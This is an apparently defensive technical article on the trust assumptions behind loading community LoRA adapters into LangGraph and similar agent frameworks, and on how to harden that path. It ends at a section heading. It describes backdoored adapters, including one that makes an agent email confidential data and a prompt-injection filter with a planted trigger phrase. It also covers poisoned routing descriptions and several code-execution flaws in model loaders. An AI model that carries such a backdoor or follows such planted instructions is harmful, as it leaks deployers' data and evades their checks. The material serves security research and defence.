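# Community model adapters in LangGraph and other agent frameworks: trust assumptions and hardening

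## Adapters, agent frameworks and the trust between them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out, for example by searching a database or sending an email. Developers usually build that software on an agent framework, such as LangChain's open-source library LangGraph, and connect it to a model. The model is often open-weight, meaning that its maker has published its weights, the numbers that define it, so anyone can download and run it.

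When a general model does a specialised job badly, developers can fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of the job, or download the result of someone else's fine-tuning. The download is often an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes how the complete model (the base model) behaves. Anyone with an account can publish an adapter on Hugging Face, the main public hub for models. An agent with access to a company's mailbox can therefore run on weights that a stranger trained on data the company has never seen.

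### What an adapter contains

Nearly all adapters for language models use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Hugging Face's *Beyond LoRA* (2026) gives a rough measure based on model cards, the descriptions that publishers write for their uploads. Of the 20,834 cards that mention exactly one technique of this family, 20,509 mention LoRA.

A language model consists largely of weight matrices, grids of numbers that multiply the data passing through each layer. Full fine-tuning changes every number in them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to leave each matrix W alone and to train two thin matrices, B and A, whose product corrects it:

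W' = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is a small number that the publisher chooses, and the constant α sets the strength of the correction. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training begins. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that the change a new task requires is simple enough for two thin matrices to express. Together, B and A hold only r(d + k) numbers, far fewer than the d × k in W.

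A real case shows how large an adapter is. Red Hat's *LoRA backdoor threat* (2026), a post by Mike Hepburn that reproduces an attack on an agent, uses an adapter for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with about half a billion parameters. The adapter has rank 16 and α of 32, and it corrects seven matrices in every layer. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the dimensions: 24 layers, 896 numbers to represent each token (a word or fragment of a word), an intermediate size of 4,864, and two key and value heads of 64 numbers each, so the key and value matrices are only 128 wide. Qwen2.5 keeps this architecture, according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), and the configuration file of a derivative model on Hugging Face lists matching sizes.

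| Matrix | Size (d × k) | Adapter parameters at rank 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 896 × 896 | 28,672 |
| Key | 128 × 896 | 16,384 |
| Value | 128 × 896 | 16,384 |
| Output | 896 × 896 | 28,672 |
| Gate | 4,864 × 896 | 92,160 |
| Up | 4,864 × 896 | 92,160 |
| Down | 896 × 4,864 | 92,160 |
| One layer | | 366,592 |
| All 24 layers | | 8,798,208 |

At four bytes per number, that comes to 35.2 MB, which agrees with the 8.8 million parameters and roughly 35 MB that Hepburn reports. A deployer can repeat the calculation for any adapter, since the configuration file that comes with the weights normally gives the rank. If the weights file is much larger than calculated, it contains something besides the declared matrices and is worth inspecting. A matching size is little evidence of safety, because a harmful adapter is the same size as a harmless one of the same rank.

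An adapter can also do more than its small file size suggests. The product BA has the same shape as W, so those 8.8 million trained numbers can shift all of the roughly 358 million in the matrices they correct. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets for instruction-following and reasoning, and fell behind only when the data exceeded the adapter's capacity. Hepburn's poisoned training set was small, at 270 examples.

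A deployer can put a trained adapter into service in two ways. One is to compute W' once and store the merged model, which runs as fast as the original but leaves no separate adapter to inspect. The other is to use a model server such as vLLM, the program that holds the model in memory and answers requests. The server keeps one copy of the base model and applies the adapter specified in each request. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) describes servers that hold thousands of adapters this way, and one company that uses hundreds across its products. Such a company can try out another adapter with almost no extra money or effort.

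Nobody seems to have published an exact count of available adapters. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) puts the number on Hugging Face at "hundreds of thousands", citing the hub's own listing. Constellation Research quotes a more precise figure of 151,448 Qwen derivatives from a Hugging Face report, but that figure covers derivative models of every kind, not only adapters.

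Many of these files would not work for the person who finds them. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) searched the hub for adapters for two model families, drew 40 at random from each, and found that 6 of the 80 passed a check against the intended base model. Most of the failures had been trained for a different base, and others had weights so close to zero that they had almost no effect. The check tested compatibility, so an adapter that failed may still work well with its own base. Still, a search result on the hub is weak evidence of what a file is, even when nobody intends harm.

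### The LangGraph loop

A LangGraph program is a graph whose nodes are functions and whose edges determine which function runs next. Every node reads and updates a shared record called the state. For a chat agent, the state is mostly the list of messages so far. A typical agent needs two nodes, one for the model and one for the tools.

Suppose a user asks which of this week's orders are late, and the developer has supplied a function for looking up orders.

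1. The model node sends the messages to the model server, along with a description of each available tool: its name, its purpose and the arguments it takes.
2. The model generates a tool call in place of an answer. This is a structured request that names the order-lookup function and gives a range of dates. Nothing has happened outside the model yet.
3. An edge inspects the newest message. Because that message contains a tool call, the tool node runs next. It finds the function by name and executes it with the model's arguments, using whatever credentials the developer gave the function.
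4. The tool node adds the result to the state as a new message.
5. The model node runs again on the longer list. If the model generates another tool call, the loop repeats. If it generates plain text, the loop ends and the user reads the answer.

The software executes the tool call in step 3, after very few checks. In a standard set-up, it checks only that the tool exists and that the arguments have the right form. It has no information about why the model produced the call, which looks the same whether it resulted from the user's question, an instruction hidden in a web page that an earlier tool fetched, or a tendency trained into the weights.

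An adapter can affect what an agent does with a company's mailbox because it changes the model's weights, which set the probability of each next token. A tool call is a sequence of tokens, so whoever trained the adapter has influenced which functions will run and with what arguments, without touching the agent's code.

Running everything in-house does not separate the model from the agent's tools, because the agent holds them wherever the model runs. In *The Mole in the Model*, Kaplan (2026) points out that many companies run open-weight models on their own machines to keep prompts away from an outside provider, which treats the network as the threat. Kaplan has an interest in the conclusion because his company, Origin, sells software that monitors agents on the machines where they run, but the argument does not depend on the product.

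### Who can see and change what

Trust here means that a person or program acts on something without checking it. The five relevant parties have very different views of the same adapter. The table's entries for the publisher and the deployer follow the threat model in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026).

| Party | Can see | Can change | Cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
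| Publisher, who uploads the adapter | Training data, training method, results of private tests | The adapter, its configuration and its description | The base model, the deployer's code, a user's prompts |
| Hub | Uploaded files and account details | Scans, labels, removal of files | The publisher's training data, the deployer's agent |
| Maintainers of the framework and model server | Their own code and the bug reports they receive | Default settings, accepted file formats, built-in checks | Which adapters and tools a deployer picks |
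| Deployer, who runs the agent | Adapter and base weights, prompts, tool calls | Choice of adapter, tools, permissions and logging | The training data, any hidden trigger |
| User | The chat window | Their own prompts | Usually the tool calls and the adapter's origin |

The deployer has the complete file and can run any test on it, but nobody can predict what the model will do by reading 8.8 million numbers. The publisher knows what went into the training data and can keep adjusting the adapter before release until it passes ordinary tests. Lelle also assumes the worst case, in which the deployer knows nothing about the publisher beyond what the hub shows. A deployer who buys an adapter under contract or gets it from a colleague knows more, though such a deployer is hardly using a community adapter.

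Malicious publishers also have a reason to make their adapters useful. *LoRATK*, a study of poisoned adapters that people share and combine, observes that users have an incentive to download an adapter that really improves performance on a task. A popular adapter with good reviews can therefore still be poisoned.

The hub receives the file before any deployer does and can provide limited help. In the official repository for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, Hugging Face labels individual files "Safe". The label reports the result of a file scan, but a hurried developer could easily take it to mean that the model behaves safely, which no file scan can establish.

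### Code that runs and behaviour that changes

A poisoned component can do harm in two distinct ways, and much of the confusion about adapter security comes from treating them as one.

An adapter can run code on the machine that loads it. Some file formats, such as Python's pickle, rebuild program objects as they load, and the instructions for rebuilding them can include any command the publisher chooses. The command runs with the loading program's permissions before the model generates any text. The damage therefore begins on the model server, with its files, passwords and network connections.

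The component can instead change what the model does. In that case, the file contains only numbers, the server loads them correctly, and every program in the chain works as designed. The harm comes later, through tool calls, and can include anything the agent is permitted to do. The tools may well run on a machine that has never held a copy of the adapter.

Safetensors, a format that stores numbers and a plain description of them, deals with code execution by leaving no place for code. It cannot deal with changed behaviour, since behaviour is what the numbers are for. The adapter in Hepburn's reproduction was a safetensors file, and with it loaded the model tried to email confidential data to an outsider. (The email tool was a stub that only wrote to a local file, and Red Hat sells the platform that the post recommends as a defence.)

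*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) divides an agent into seven layers, from the underlying model up to governance, and argues that a control at one layer has zero power to detect an attack localised at another. This fits a scanner that searches an adapter file for code, because a backdoor in the weights is stored only as numbers. Taken literally, though, the claim would mislead anyone defending an agent, because a backdoor that sends email begins in the weights and ends in a tool call, which the deployer can log or block.

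### Backdoors and how researchers measure them

A backdoor is behaviour trained into a model's weights that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger can be a fixed phrase or a topic, as in the email demonstration, where confidential drug-research data triggered it. Without the trigger, the model works as advertised, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor.

Researchers measure how well a backdoor works by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which it does what its author intended. In one experiment, Lelle trained adapters that turn a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model into a filter for prompt injections, which are texts that try to slip instructions into a model. The filter labels each prompt as an injection or as benign. The backdoor was meant to make it label an injection as benign when the prompt contained the trigger phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2",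 which is styled as a citation of an internet standard.

The test set had 116 prompts, 60 of them injections. Lelle put the trigger in front of those 60. An adapter trained on clean data let 1 of them through, an attack success rate of 1.7%. An adapter whose training data included 25 poisoned examples let all 60 through. Both adapters scored 95.7% on the 116 prompts without the trigger, so a deployer who compared only their accuracy would have no reason to prefer either one.

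Even the clean adapter missed once, so an attack success rate means little without the rate for an unpoisoned model beside it. Sample size matters too, since 60 successes out of 60 are compatible with a true rate of about 95%. Authors also count success differently. Lelle counts an unreadable answer to a triggered injection as a success for the attacker, reasoning that a filter that fails to answer has failed to block. Another author might exclude such answers, which makes small differences between papers hard to interpret.

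A detector's false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it wrongly flags. Suppose 10 of 1,010 adapters are poisoned, and a detector with a false-positive rate of 5% catches 9 of them. It would also flag 50 of the 1,000 harmless adapters, so only 9 of its 59 alarms would be real. A deployer who vets a handful of adapters a year could investigate each alarm by hand, but on a hub with 300,000 harmless adapters the same detector would raise 15,000 false alarms.

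## How a community adapter reaches a LangGraph agent

LangGraph does not load model weights. Its model node calls a model object, usually from the LangChain library, and that object either holds the weights or sends the messages to a program that does. Any check on an adapter therefore has to come from the loading software or the deployer. In most set-ups, an adapter reaches the agent by one of four routes.

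| Route | What the deployer supplies | What finds the files | What LangGraph works with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading in the agent's own process | Names of the base model and the adapter | Hugging Face's Transformers and PEFT libraries | A model object in the same Python process |
| Serving with vLLM | A label, plus a path or hub name | vLLM, when the server starts | A server address and the label |
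| Merging before deployment | The path of a complete model | The program that did the merging | Usually an address and an ordinary model name |
| Running locally with Ollama | A recipe naming the base and the adapter | Ollama | A local address and a name |

### Loading in the agent's own process

Transformers loads the base model, and PEFT (short for parameter-efficient fine-tuning) attaches the adapter to it. pavan01729's *Adaptive Minds*, a collection of 124 adapters on Hugging Face, gives the usual recipe:

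1. Transformers receives the name of a base model, such as Qwen/Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, downloads the files from the hub and builds the model in memory.
2. Transformers loads the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, from the same repository.
3. PEFT receives the model object and the adapter's hub name. It downloads the adapter's configuration and weights and attaches them to the model.

For an agent, the developer then wraps the result in a LangChain class for Hugging Face models and passes it to the model node.

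Hugging Face shows nearly the same recipe on adapter pages. For example, lokahq's *Trinity-Mini-AI-Scientist* is an adapter trained for scientific tool use and drug-discovery workflows, which makes it a natural candidate for an agent. The short recipe on its page identifies both the base model and the adapter only by name. Neither recipe specifies a revision, the identifier of one exact version, so a new machine downloads whatever version is in the publisher's repository that day.

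The libraries need matrices of the right shape for the arithmetic to work, but they do not compare the adapter's behaviour with its description. Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format* says that PEFT saves adapters as safetensors by default and describes the older .bin format as susceptible to security vulnerabilities. But that default only affects how publishers save adapters, and pavan01729's collection contains both formats. A deployer has to check both the files and the setting that lets Transformers run Python code from a model's repository, which the next section covers.

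Some adapter folders in the collection include a tokenizer and a chat template as well as weights. The chat template turns a list of messages into the text a model reads. The recipe above takes the tokenizer from the base model's repository. A developer who instead takes it from the adapter's folder lets the adapter's publisher decide how the system prompt, the user's words and the tool results are laid out.

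Transformers can also accept an adapter's name alone. It then reads the base model's name from the adapter's configuration file, so the adapter's publisher also chooses the base model.

This route needs no server, which suits experiments, but it loads the stranger's files into the same process as the agent's tools and credentials. If loading the adapter runs hostile code, that code can read the mailbox password directly.

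### Serving with vLLM

On this route, the deployer registers the adapter when starting the server. The example in vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* turns on adapter support for a Llama 3.2 model and adds the setting `sql-lora=jeeejeee/llama32-3b-text2sql-spider`. The part before the equals sign is a label the deployer chooses, and the rest gives the adapter's location.

The source code of vLLM interprets that second part in a fixed order:

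1. If it is an absolute path, vLLM uses it unchanged, whether or not anything exists there.
2. If it begins with a tilde, vLLM fills in the user's home directory.
3. If it matches a file or folder relative to the server's working directory, vLLM uses that.
4. Otherwise, vLLM treats it as a repository name and downloads the repository, from Hugging Face unless the deployer has selected the ModelScope hub.

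Because of the fourth step, a missing local folder could lead vLLM to load a stranger's adapter. Suppose a deployer writes `adapters/billing`, meaning a local folder, but a faulty build script fails to copy the folder. vLLM then requests the repository "billing" from the Hugging Face account "adapters". Normally no such repository exists, so the download fails and the server logs an error. If a stranger had registered that account and uploaded a compatible adapter, the server would load it under the deployer's trusted label. This scenario is an inference from the code, not a reported attack. An absolute path prevents it, because vLLM never looks up absolute paths on a hub.

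The download request contains the repository's name but no revision. An older example in vLLM's documentation used a local folder path containing a commit ID, which identified one version. The current example uses only the hub name, which is easier to read but doesn't specify a version.

While loading an adapter, vLLM checks that it can run it. It raises an error if a weight's name does not match a supported pattern, and it allows only one full classification module per adapter. The deployer also sets a maximum rank. Adapters for mixture-of-experts models, which divide some layers into many parallel parts, come in two layouts, and in the mode that mixes them, vLLM relies on the deployer to specify each adapter's layout. A wrong setting produces garbage output with no error at load time. vLLM's loading checks catch incompatible files, but a backdoored adapter in the standard format passes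 them all. Red Hat served the poisoned email adapter through vLLM 0.25.1 without altering the server's code.

The running server lists `sql-lora` alongside the base model. A client selects the adapter as it would any other model, by putting that name in the request's "model" field. The LangGraph developer therefore gives LangChain's chat-model class the server's address and the name `sql-lora`. From those two settings, the developer cannot tell whether the name refers to an adapter, a merged model or something a colleague recently swapped in.

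The server's own list also gives the adapter's location in its "root" field and can name the base model in its "parent" field. An agent could read both at start-up and refuse to run if either was unexpected. That would catch an obvious mix-up, but in vLLM's example the root is only the hub name, with no version or hash. The parent is the name the deployer declared in the start command, and the short form of that setting omits it.

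A request that names only the base model may still run with an adapter. For some speech and image models, vLLM lets the operator register a default adapter for a type of input. IBM's Granite Speech needs one for audio, and once it is registered, vLLM applies it whenever a request contains audio. The operator has to turn this feature on, but an audit that reads only the agent's code would miss the adapter.

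vLLM can also add adapters while it is running, which is off by default and which the section on adapter identity takes up. Compared with in-process loading, a separate server keeps the adapter's files away from the agent's tool credentials, provided the deployer has not put those credentials on the server too. It does nothing about harmful tool calls, which travel back to the agent in ordinary responses.

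### Merging and local runners

A deployer who needs speed may merge the adapter into the base weights, as ApXML's *Merging PEFT Adapters*, a page from an online course, recommends. Merging requires the adapter's files, so it carries the same loading risks as the first route, only earlier and perhaps on a build machine. The result is then served like any other complete model. Swift's *VLLM Inference Acceleration and Deployment*, from the documentation of a fine-tuning toolkit, shows a folder called `checkpoint-100-merged` passed to vLLM as the model. Nothing on the server except the word "merged" in the folder's name indicates that an adapter was involved, and the server's model list shows no parent. A publisher can also merge before uploading, so that the deployer never handles an adapter. Only a build record that names the base, the adapter and their versions preserves the link between the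 merged model and its sources.

Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machine, builds a model from a short file called a Modelfile. One line names the base model and another gives the path to the adapter. The developer names the combined model, and Ollama serves it under that name at a local address, which the developer gives to a LangChain class. Because the path is local, downloading the adapter is a separate and visible step. The Modelfile can also set a system prompt and a prompt template, so one copied from a stranger can change the agent's instructions as well as its weights. Ollama's documentation has long warned that an adapter behaves erratically on a base model other than the one it was trained on, so the developer has to make sure that the two match.

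### How other agent frameworks compare

Adapters reach an agent in much the same way in other frameworks as in LangGraph. The table describes the frameworks' 2025 releases. Setting names can change between releases, so a developer should check the installed version.

| Framework | Settings for a served model | Loading in the same process | How the model requests an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, with LangChain | Model name and address | LangChain's Hugging Face classes | Structured tool call |
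| LlamaIndex | Model name and address | Its own Hugging Face class | Structured tool call, or text that the framework parses |
| CrewAI | Model name and address | Usually left to a separate server | Structured tool call, or text that the framework parses |
| smolagents | Model name and address | Its own Transformers class | Python code or a structured tool call, depending on the agent type |

The second column is the same in every row because all four can use the request format that OpenAI introduced and vLLM copies. That format has a field for the model's name but no field for an adapter's hash or publisher.

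The last column matters more to someone worried about a poisoned adapter. A deployer can check a structured call against a list of allowed functions. The code agent in smolagents, a small library from Hugging Face, writes Python that can combine several tools, loop over results and transform data before sending it. The library restricts what that code may do, but the deployer will find it harder to decide in advance which programs are acceptable.

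### Letting the model choose the adapter

On all these routes, a person decides which adapter the agent uses. Shekar and Krishnan (2025), in *Adaptive Minds*, hand that decision to the base model by presenting adapters as tools. Their system works as follows:

1. A configuration file stores each adapter's name, a description of its subject, keywords and a system prompt.
2. At start-up, the software assembles a routing prompt from those entries.
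3. The base model reads the user's question with the routing prompt and replies with the name of one adapter.
4. The software can compare that name with the list of known adapters and fall back on a general one if it finds no match.
5. The chosen adapter writes the answer, guided by its own system prompt.

The first version of the system used LangGraph to coordinate the router and the experts, though Shekar and Krishnan note that other frameworks or custom code could do the same. An expanded 2026 version of the paper presents the agent loop as its own algorithm and does not mention LangGraph. It describes two back ends: PEFT, which switches adapters inside a loaded model, and vLLM, where calling a tool means putting a different label in the "model" field. A developer copying the LangGraph design should therefore start from the 2025 description and check what the current code does.

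In the first test, the router placed all 25 questions correctly, five from each of five subjects. A router that only counted keywords scored 48.3%, but that comparison must have used a different set of questions, because its 42.9% score on finance is impossible with five questions. The expanded study used 30 adapters and 60 hand-written questions, and the router chose correctly for 59 of them (98.3%). A sample of that size is compatible with a true rate from about 91% to over 99%.

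Those 60 questions contained strong hints, such as the word "regex" in questions about regular expressions. Shekar and Krishnan also tested the router on 100 questions from each of six existing test sets. It picked the matching adapter 93% to 97% of the time on the four sets whose questions tend to contain telltale words. It did so 23% of the time on everyday questions meant for an adapter that writes SPARQL, a database query language, and 1% of the time on requests meant for an adapter trained in function calling, such as finding a flight between two airports.

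The router usually fell back on the base model, which Shekar and Krishnan consider correct behaviour for a question that does not ask for a specialist. This is reasonable when someone asks who a painter's student was and wants a name rather than a database query. It is less convincing for the flight request, since an agent has to call a function to find a flight. In a different experiment, they report 95% correct routing on the SPARQL benchmark, so the wording around a question probably matters a great deal.

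When the router finds the right adapter, the benefit can be large. On Spider, a benchmark for writing SQL queries, the base model scored 12.3% and the full system with routing scored 39.7%. Some of the biggest gains came from learning an answer format. On a legal classification test, the score rose from 0% to 84%, largely because the adapter used the numeric labels the scorer required, while the base model had invented its own.

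#### What the design assumes about descriptions

The router selects an adapter by its description, without measuring its quality or honesty. This caused no obvious problem in the experiments because the researchers controlled the configuration file. If a deployer copied descriptions into that file from publishers' model cards, each publisher would be writing part of the prompt that decides which adapter runs. Any effect on the router's choice is an inference, since Shekar and Krishnan did not test misleading descriptions.

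A dishonest publisher could write a description broad enough to attract questions meant for other adapters. Shekar and Krishnan found that an adapter receives more questions when its keywords overlap more with the words in them, which suggests that a well-chosen list of common words would help. An adapter can also draw most of the traffic without any dishonesty. In their test on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the router sent 168 to an adapter trained to write out long chains of reasoning. Accuracy fell from 33.8% for the base model alone to 13.1%, mostly because the long answers did not fit the format the scorer required. With a newer base model, accuracy did not change. The first result is still hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that weaker adapters "do not break it, they simply are not selected".

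The description could also contain instructions to the base model, for example to prefer this adapter whenever a message mentions a contract. Chu describes the equivalent attack on ordinary tools, in which a malicious tool server hides instructions in its tool descriptions to extract sensitive data. The check in step 4 would not help, because the dishonest adapter's name is on the list.

Developers can avoid most of this risk by writing the descriptions themselves, but that takes work. The page for pavan01729's collection lists 124 adapters by name and has no individual descriptions for most of them. Two are called `s1` and `s2`, and another has a name ending in "hacked", probably a label for a training run that went wrong. Describing these accurately would require testing them.

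The expanded system can also produce new adapters for itself. In one example, a pipeline collected text from 66 web addresses, turned it into 302 questions and answers, trained an adapter on electrical drawings in about 21 minutes and made it available to the router. That adapter had no publisher to vet, and its training data came from the people who wrote the web pages. Shekar and Krishnan list the safety requirements of this arrangement among their open questions.

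The design does have one security advantage. Every choice of adapter is an explicit step, so the system can log which adapter answered each question. An agent built on a merged model cannot keep such a record.

### What the maintainers protect and what they leave to the deployer

vLLM's maintainers set out their side of the arrangement in vLLM's *Security* guide. They leave several risky features off unless an operator turns them on: loading adapters at run time, connecting the server to tools, and accepting extra web routes from plugins. They also limit the size of media files, so that one request cannot exhaust the server's memory.

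The operator is responsible for much of the rest. Traffic between machines in a multi-machine set-up is unprotected by default and should run on an isolated network. vLLM loads its cached files without verifying their integrity, and some are in formats that can run code, so only trusted users should be able to write to the cache. Many deployers probably assume the API key protects the whole server, but it covers only certain groups of addresses. A request to `/invocations` reaches the same model without a key. The guide lists `/inference/v1/generate` as protected in one place and unprotected in another, so an operator should test it.

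The maintainers recommend a reverse proxy, a program that forwards only approved kinds of request. vLLM's *Security Policy* refers readers who want advice on handling models safely to the policy of PyTorch, the library vLLM uses for its calculations. None of these protections covers behavior an adapter learned in training.

The other projects divide the work similarly. PEFT contributes the safer file format. Transformers has long advised users to prefer safetensors and to fix a revision before running code from a repository. LangChain has long advised users to give an agent only the permissions it needs and to assume that it may use them in any way they allow. That advice suits poisoned adapters well because it limits the damage even if nobody detects the poisoning, but it leaves all the work to the deployer.

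There is a good case for this division, though the maintainers state only parts of it. A server cannot distinguish a student's experimental adapter from a bank's production one. Some users need to replace adapters while the server runs, as in reinforcement learning, where a program may update an adapter repeatedly, but others should turn this feature off. Authentication can also slow communication, which is why PyTorch omits it between machines. A company that already has firewalls and access rules can apply them to every service at once, which is more reliable than depending on each program's own controls.

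Hepburn argues in a post for Red Hat that teams copy development configurations, including the setting that enables run-time loading, into production without review. He does not say how often this happens. He also objects to downloading adapters from the public hub at start-up, because if the server fetches the adapter each time it starts, a change by the publisher goes live without anyone at the company deciding to deploy it. He recommends keeping approved adapters in a private store and identifying each by a SHA-256 digest, a fingerprint computed from the file's contents.

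That is sound advice, but following it takes more than a vLLM setting. Hepburn's sample configuration describes the path `/mnt/adapters/approved-v1.2.3` as pinned by digest, but the path contains only a version number, which anyone with write access could reuse. The check has to happen when a script copies the file into that folder.

Other servers show that stricter defaults are practical. Modular's server accepts only local adapter paths and raises an error if the weights are not in safetensors format. NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters*, part of the documentation for its Dynamo serving software, marks each source with a prefix: `file://` for a local folder, `s3://` for cloud storage and `hf://` for Hugging Face. Such a prefix lets a server avoid querying a public hub when a local folder is missing.

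The critics have the better argument on names and versions. Requiring a prefix and a revision would mean typing a few extra characters, and a server could still offer a looser mode for experiments. The maintainers are right that responsibility for behaviour lies elsewhere, because no loader can determine from the weights what a model will do with access to a mailbox. A deployer can already get most of the benefit of stricter defaults by downloading one chosen revision, storing it in a folder that the server can read but not change, and giving vLLM the absolute path.

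## Files that can run code when a model is loaded

A deployer who has stored one fixed revision of an adapter still has to decide which files to open, because a repository usually holds more than weights. Terax's *testmodel*, an ordinary adapter on Hugging Face, has seven uploaded files. A loader needs only the weights and the adapter's configuration. The other five are a description, three tokenizer files and a record of the training settings. The table covers these files and two kinds found in other repositories.

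| File | What it holds | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| `adapter_model.safetensors` | The adapter's numbers and a header | Supply numbers only |
| `adapter_model.bin` or `.pt` | The same numbers in pickle format | Run code, unless the loader restricts it |
| `adapter_config.json` | Rank, matrices to correct, name of the base model | Send some loaders to another repository |
| Tokenizer files and chat template | Rules for turning messages into tokens | Change the text of every prompt |
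| Python files | Custom model code | Run if the deployer allows remote code |
| `training_args.bin` | Training settings, in pickle format | Nothing, unless somebody opens it |
| `README.md` | The publisher's description | Persuade a reader to run something |

### Pickle and safetensors

A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding saved objects, and these instructions can import a function by name and call it with stored arguments. An ordinary weights file needs a few such calls to turn bytes back into matrices. A hostile file can name a function that starts a command shell, and a reader that doesn't restrict which functions can be called will run it.

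The PyTorch announcement *BC-Breaking Change* describes unrestricted loading as inherently unsafe for this reason. Most loaders read pickled weights with PyTorch, whose loading function, `torch.load`, also has a restricted mode called `weights_only`. This mode permits only the functions and types that weights normally need. The developers made it the default in version 2.6. Before that, loading was unrestricted unless the programmer turned the mode on.

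The restricted mode has also had security flaws. One, CVE-2025-32434 (CVE numbers identify publicly reported security flaws), was fixed in version 2.6.0, and a thread on the PyTorch developer forum discusses how to apply that fix to the much older 2.1.2. GitLab's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* describes another, in which a crafted file corrupts memory in restricted mode and may run code.

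A safetensors file contains no instructions to run when the model is loaded. It starts with a header that lists each matrix's name, number type, shape and position, followed by the raw numbers. The program that reads the file could still have a bug.

PEFT, Transformers and vLLM all prefer safetensors, and all three still accept pickle when they find no safetensors file:

- **vLLM.** The source code of vLLM looks for `adapter_model.safetensors`, then for the `.bin` file, then for the `.pt` file. It reads the two older formats in restricted mode.
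- **PEFT.** An older copy of Hugging Face's *save_and_load.py*, the PEFT file that handles weights, uses the same order but calls `torch.load` without choosing a mode. With a PyTorch version before 2.6, that means unrestricted pickle. Newer versions of PEFT ask for restricted mode explicitly.
- **Transformers.** A copy of Hugging Face's Transformers code that requires PEFT 0.19.1 or later tries the safetensors name and then the `.bin` name. It has an option called `use_safetensors`, but setting it to true does not appear to block the fallback for adapters, because the code switches the option off again when it tries the second name.

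A repository with only a `.bin` file will therefore load in all three, perhaps without the deployer noticing. In current versions, the restricted mode makes this much less dangerous than it used to be. An old notebook or server image may lack that protection, which depends as much on the age of the installed PyTorch as on the age of PEFT.

OSV's *CVE-2026-71281* (2026), an entry in an open database of software flaws, describes a flaw in two PEFT features, LoRA-GA and CorDA, that calculate good starting values for an adapter before training. Both can save the results in a cache file and later reload them with a bare `torch.load` call, so a poisoned cache file can run code. OSV lists versions up to 0.19.1 as affected. Corgea's *CVE-2026-71281*, an analysis by a company that sells code scanning, found the same calls in 0.20.0, so upgrading to that version may not fix the flaw.

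OSV rates the flaw at 8.8 out of 10, which overstates the danger to people who only run finished adapters, because the affected code prepares adapters for training. Corgea notes that PEFT has a safer function for ordinary weights. Corgea also argues that common PyTorch installations still permit full pickle loading, but PyTorch 2.6 and later use the restricted mode by default. The people most exposed are those who train adapters on older versions and share cache files between users or jobs.

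### Python code from the repository

Transformers includes code for the common model architectures. For an unusual one, a publisher can put Python files in the repository and add an `auto_map` field to the model's `config.json` to specify which class to load from which file. Transformers is supposed to import that code only if the developer sets `trust_remote_code` to true. The default is false.

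An adapter seldom needs this setting, because it adjusts matrices in an existing architecture. If the base is a standard Llama or Qwen model and the model card lists remote code as a requirement, the publisher should explain why. Some base models do need the setting, and a deployer who enables it is choosing to run a stranger's code and should read that code first.

Many companies forbid turning the setting on. That's a good rule, but in 2025 and 2026 two widely used loaders had flaws that let a repository run code even with the setting off.

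#### The vLLM flaw

When vLLM starts, it reads the model's configuration to work out which architecture to build. From version 0.10.1 until the fix in 0.14.0, it also ran the Python file named in any `auto_map` entry in that configuration. *CVE-2026-22807 Detail* (2026), from the US government's National Vulnerability Database, explains that vLLM did this without checking `trust_remote_code`. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2010* confirms that the code ran even when the setting was false.

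The code ran at start-up, before the server accepted any requests, so an attacker did not need access to the server's API but did need some influence over the model repository or folder that the deployer had chosen. The publisher of a community model with an adapter already merged into it would have that influence. The publisher of a separate adapter is less likely to, because a vLLM deployer names the base model independently.

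#### The Transformers flaw

Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated remote code execution in huggingface transformers via config injection* describes a less obvious route, CVE-2026-4372, which the security company found by following data from `config.json` through the library. Three pieces of code combined to cause it:

1. Transformers copied every field of `config.json` onto an internal object, including fields that only the library itself was meant to set.
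2. One of those internal fields, `_attn_implementation_internal`, selects the routine that computes attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. The library cleaned the public version of this field on reading and removed the internal version on writing. Nothing removed the internal version on reading.
3. If the value had the form of a repository name, an owner and a project separated by a slash, Transformers treated it as a source of kernels, which are fast routines for graphics processors. It downloaded the package and imported it, and Python runs a package's start-up code on import.

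All of this happened during the ordinary loading call, before it returned a model object. A reviewer would have found no Python in the model's own repository, only one line of configuration that pointed elsewhere.

According to Pluto Security, the flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x on machines that also had the optional `kernels` package, and Hugging Face fixed it in 5.3.0, released on 4 March 2026. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-42943* (2026) gives a wider range, all versions before 5.3.0. In either case, the remedy is to upgrade to 5.3.0 or later.

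The number of people at risk is harder to establish. Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of affected Transformers versions during the 27 weeks before the fix, but only about 1.7 million downloads of `kernels`. It argues that the second requirement concentrated the risk on valuable machines without reducing it, because every set-up that runs models on graphics processors has `kernels`. The download counts cast doubt on that argument, since the affected versions were downloaded more than 130 times as often as `kernels`. Downloads are a poor count of machines because automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly, but most users of the affected versions were probably not exposed. Users have still been slow to update, and affected versions made up about 23% of weekly downloads nearly three months after the fix.

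Flaws of this type keep appearing. OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) describes one in Transformers 5.2.0, where a LightGlue model's configuration could enable remote code even when the developer had refused it. LightGlue matches points between images, so few LangGraph agents would load it. ZeroPath, a security vendor, counts at least four ways around `trust_remote_code` in Hugging Face's libraries, including one in the image-generation library Diffusers. The setting is still worth keeping off, but bugs in the loader can bypass it.

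### What the adapter's configuration can fetch

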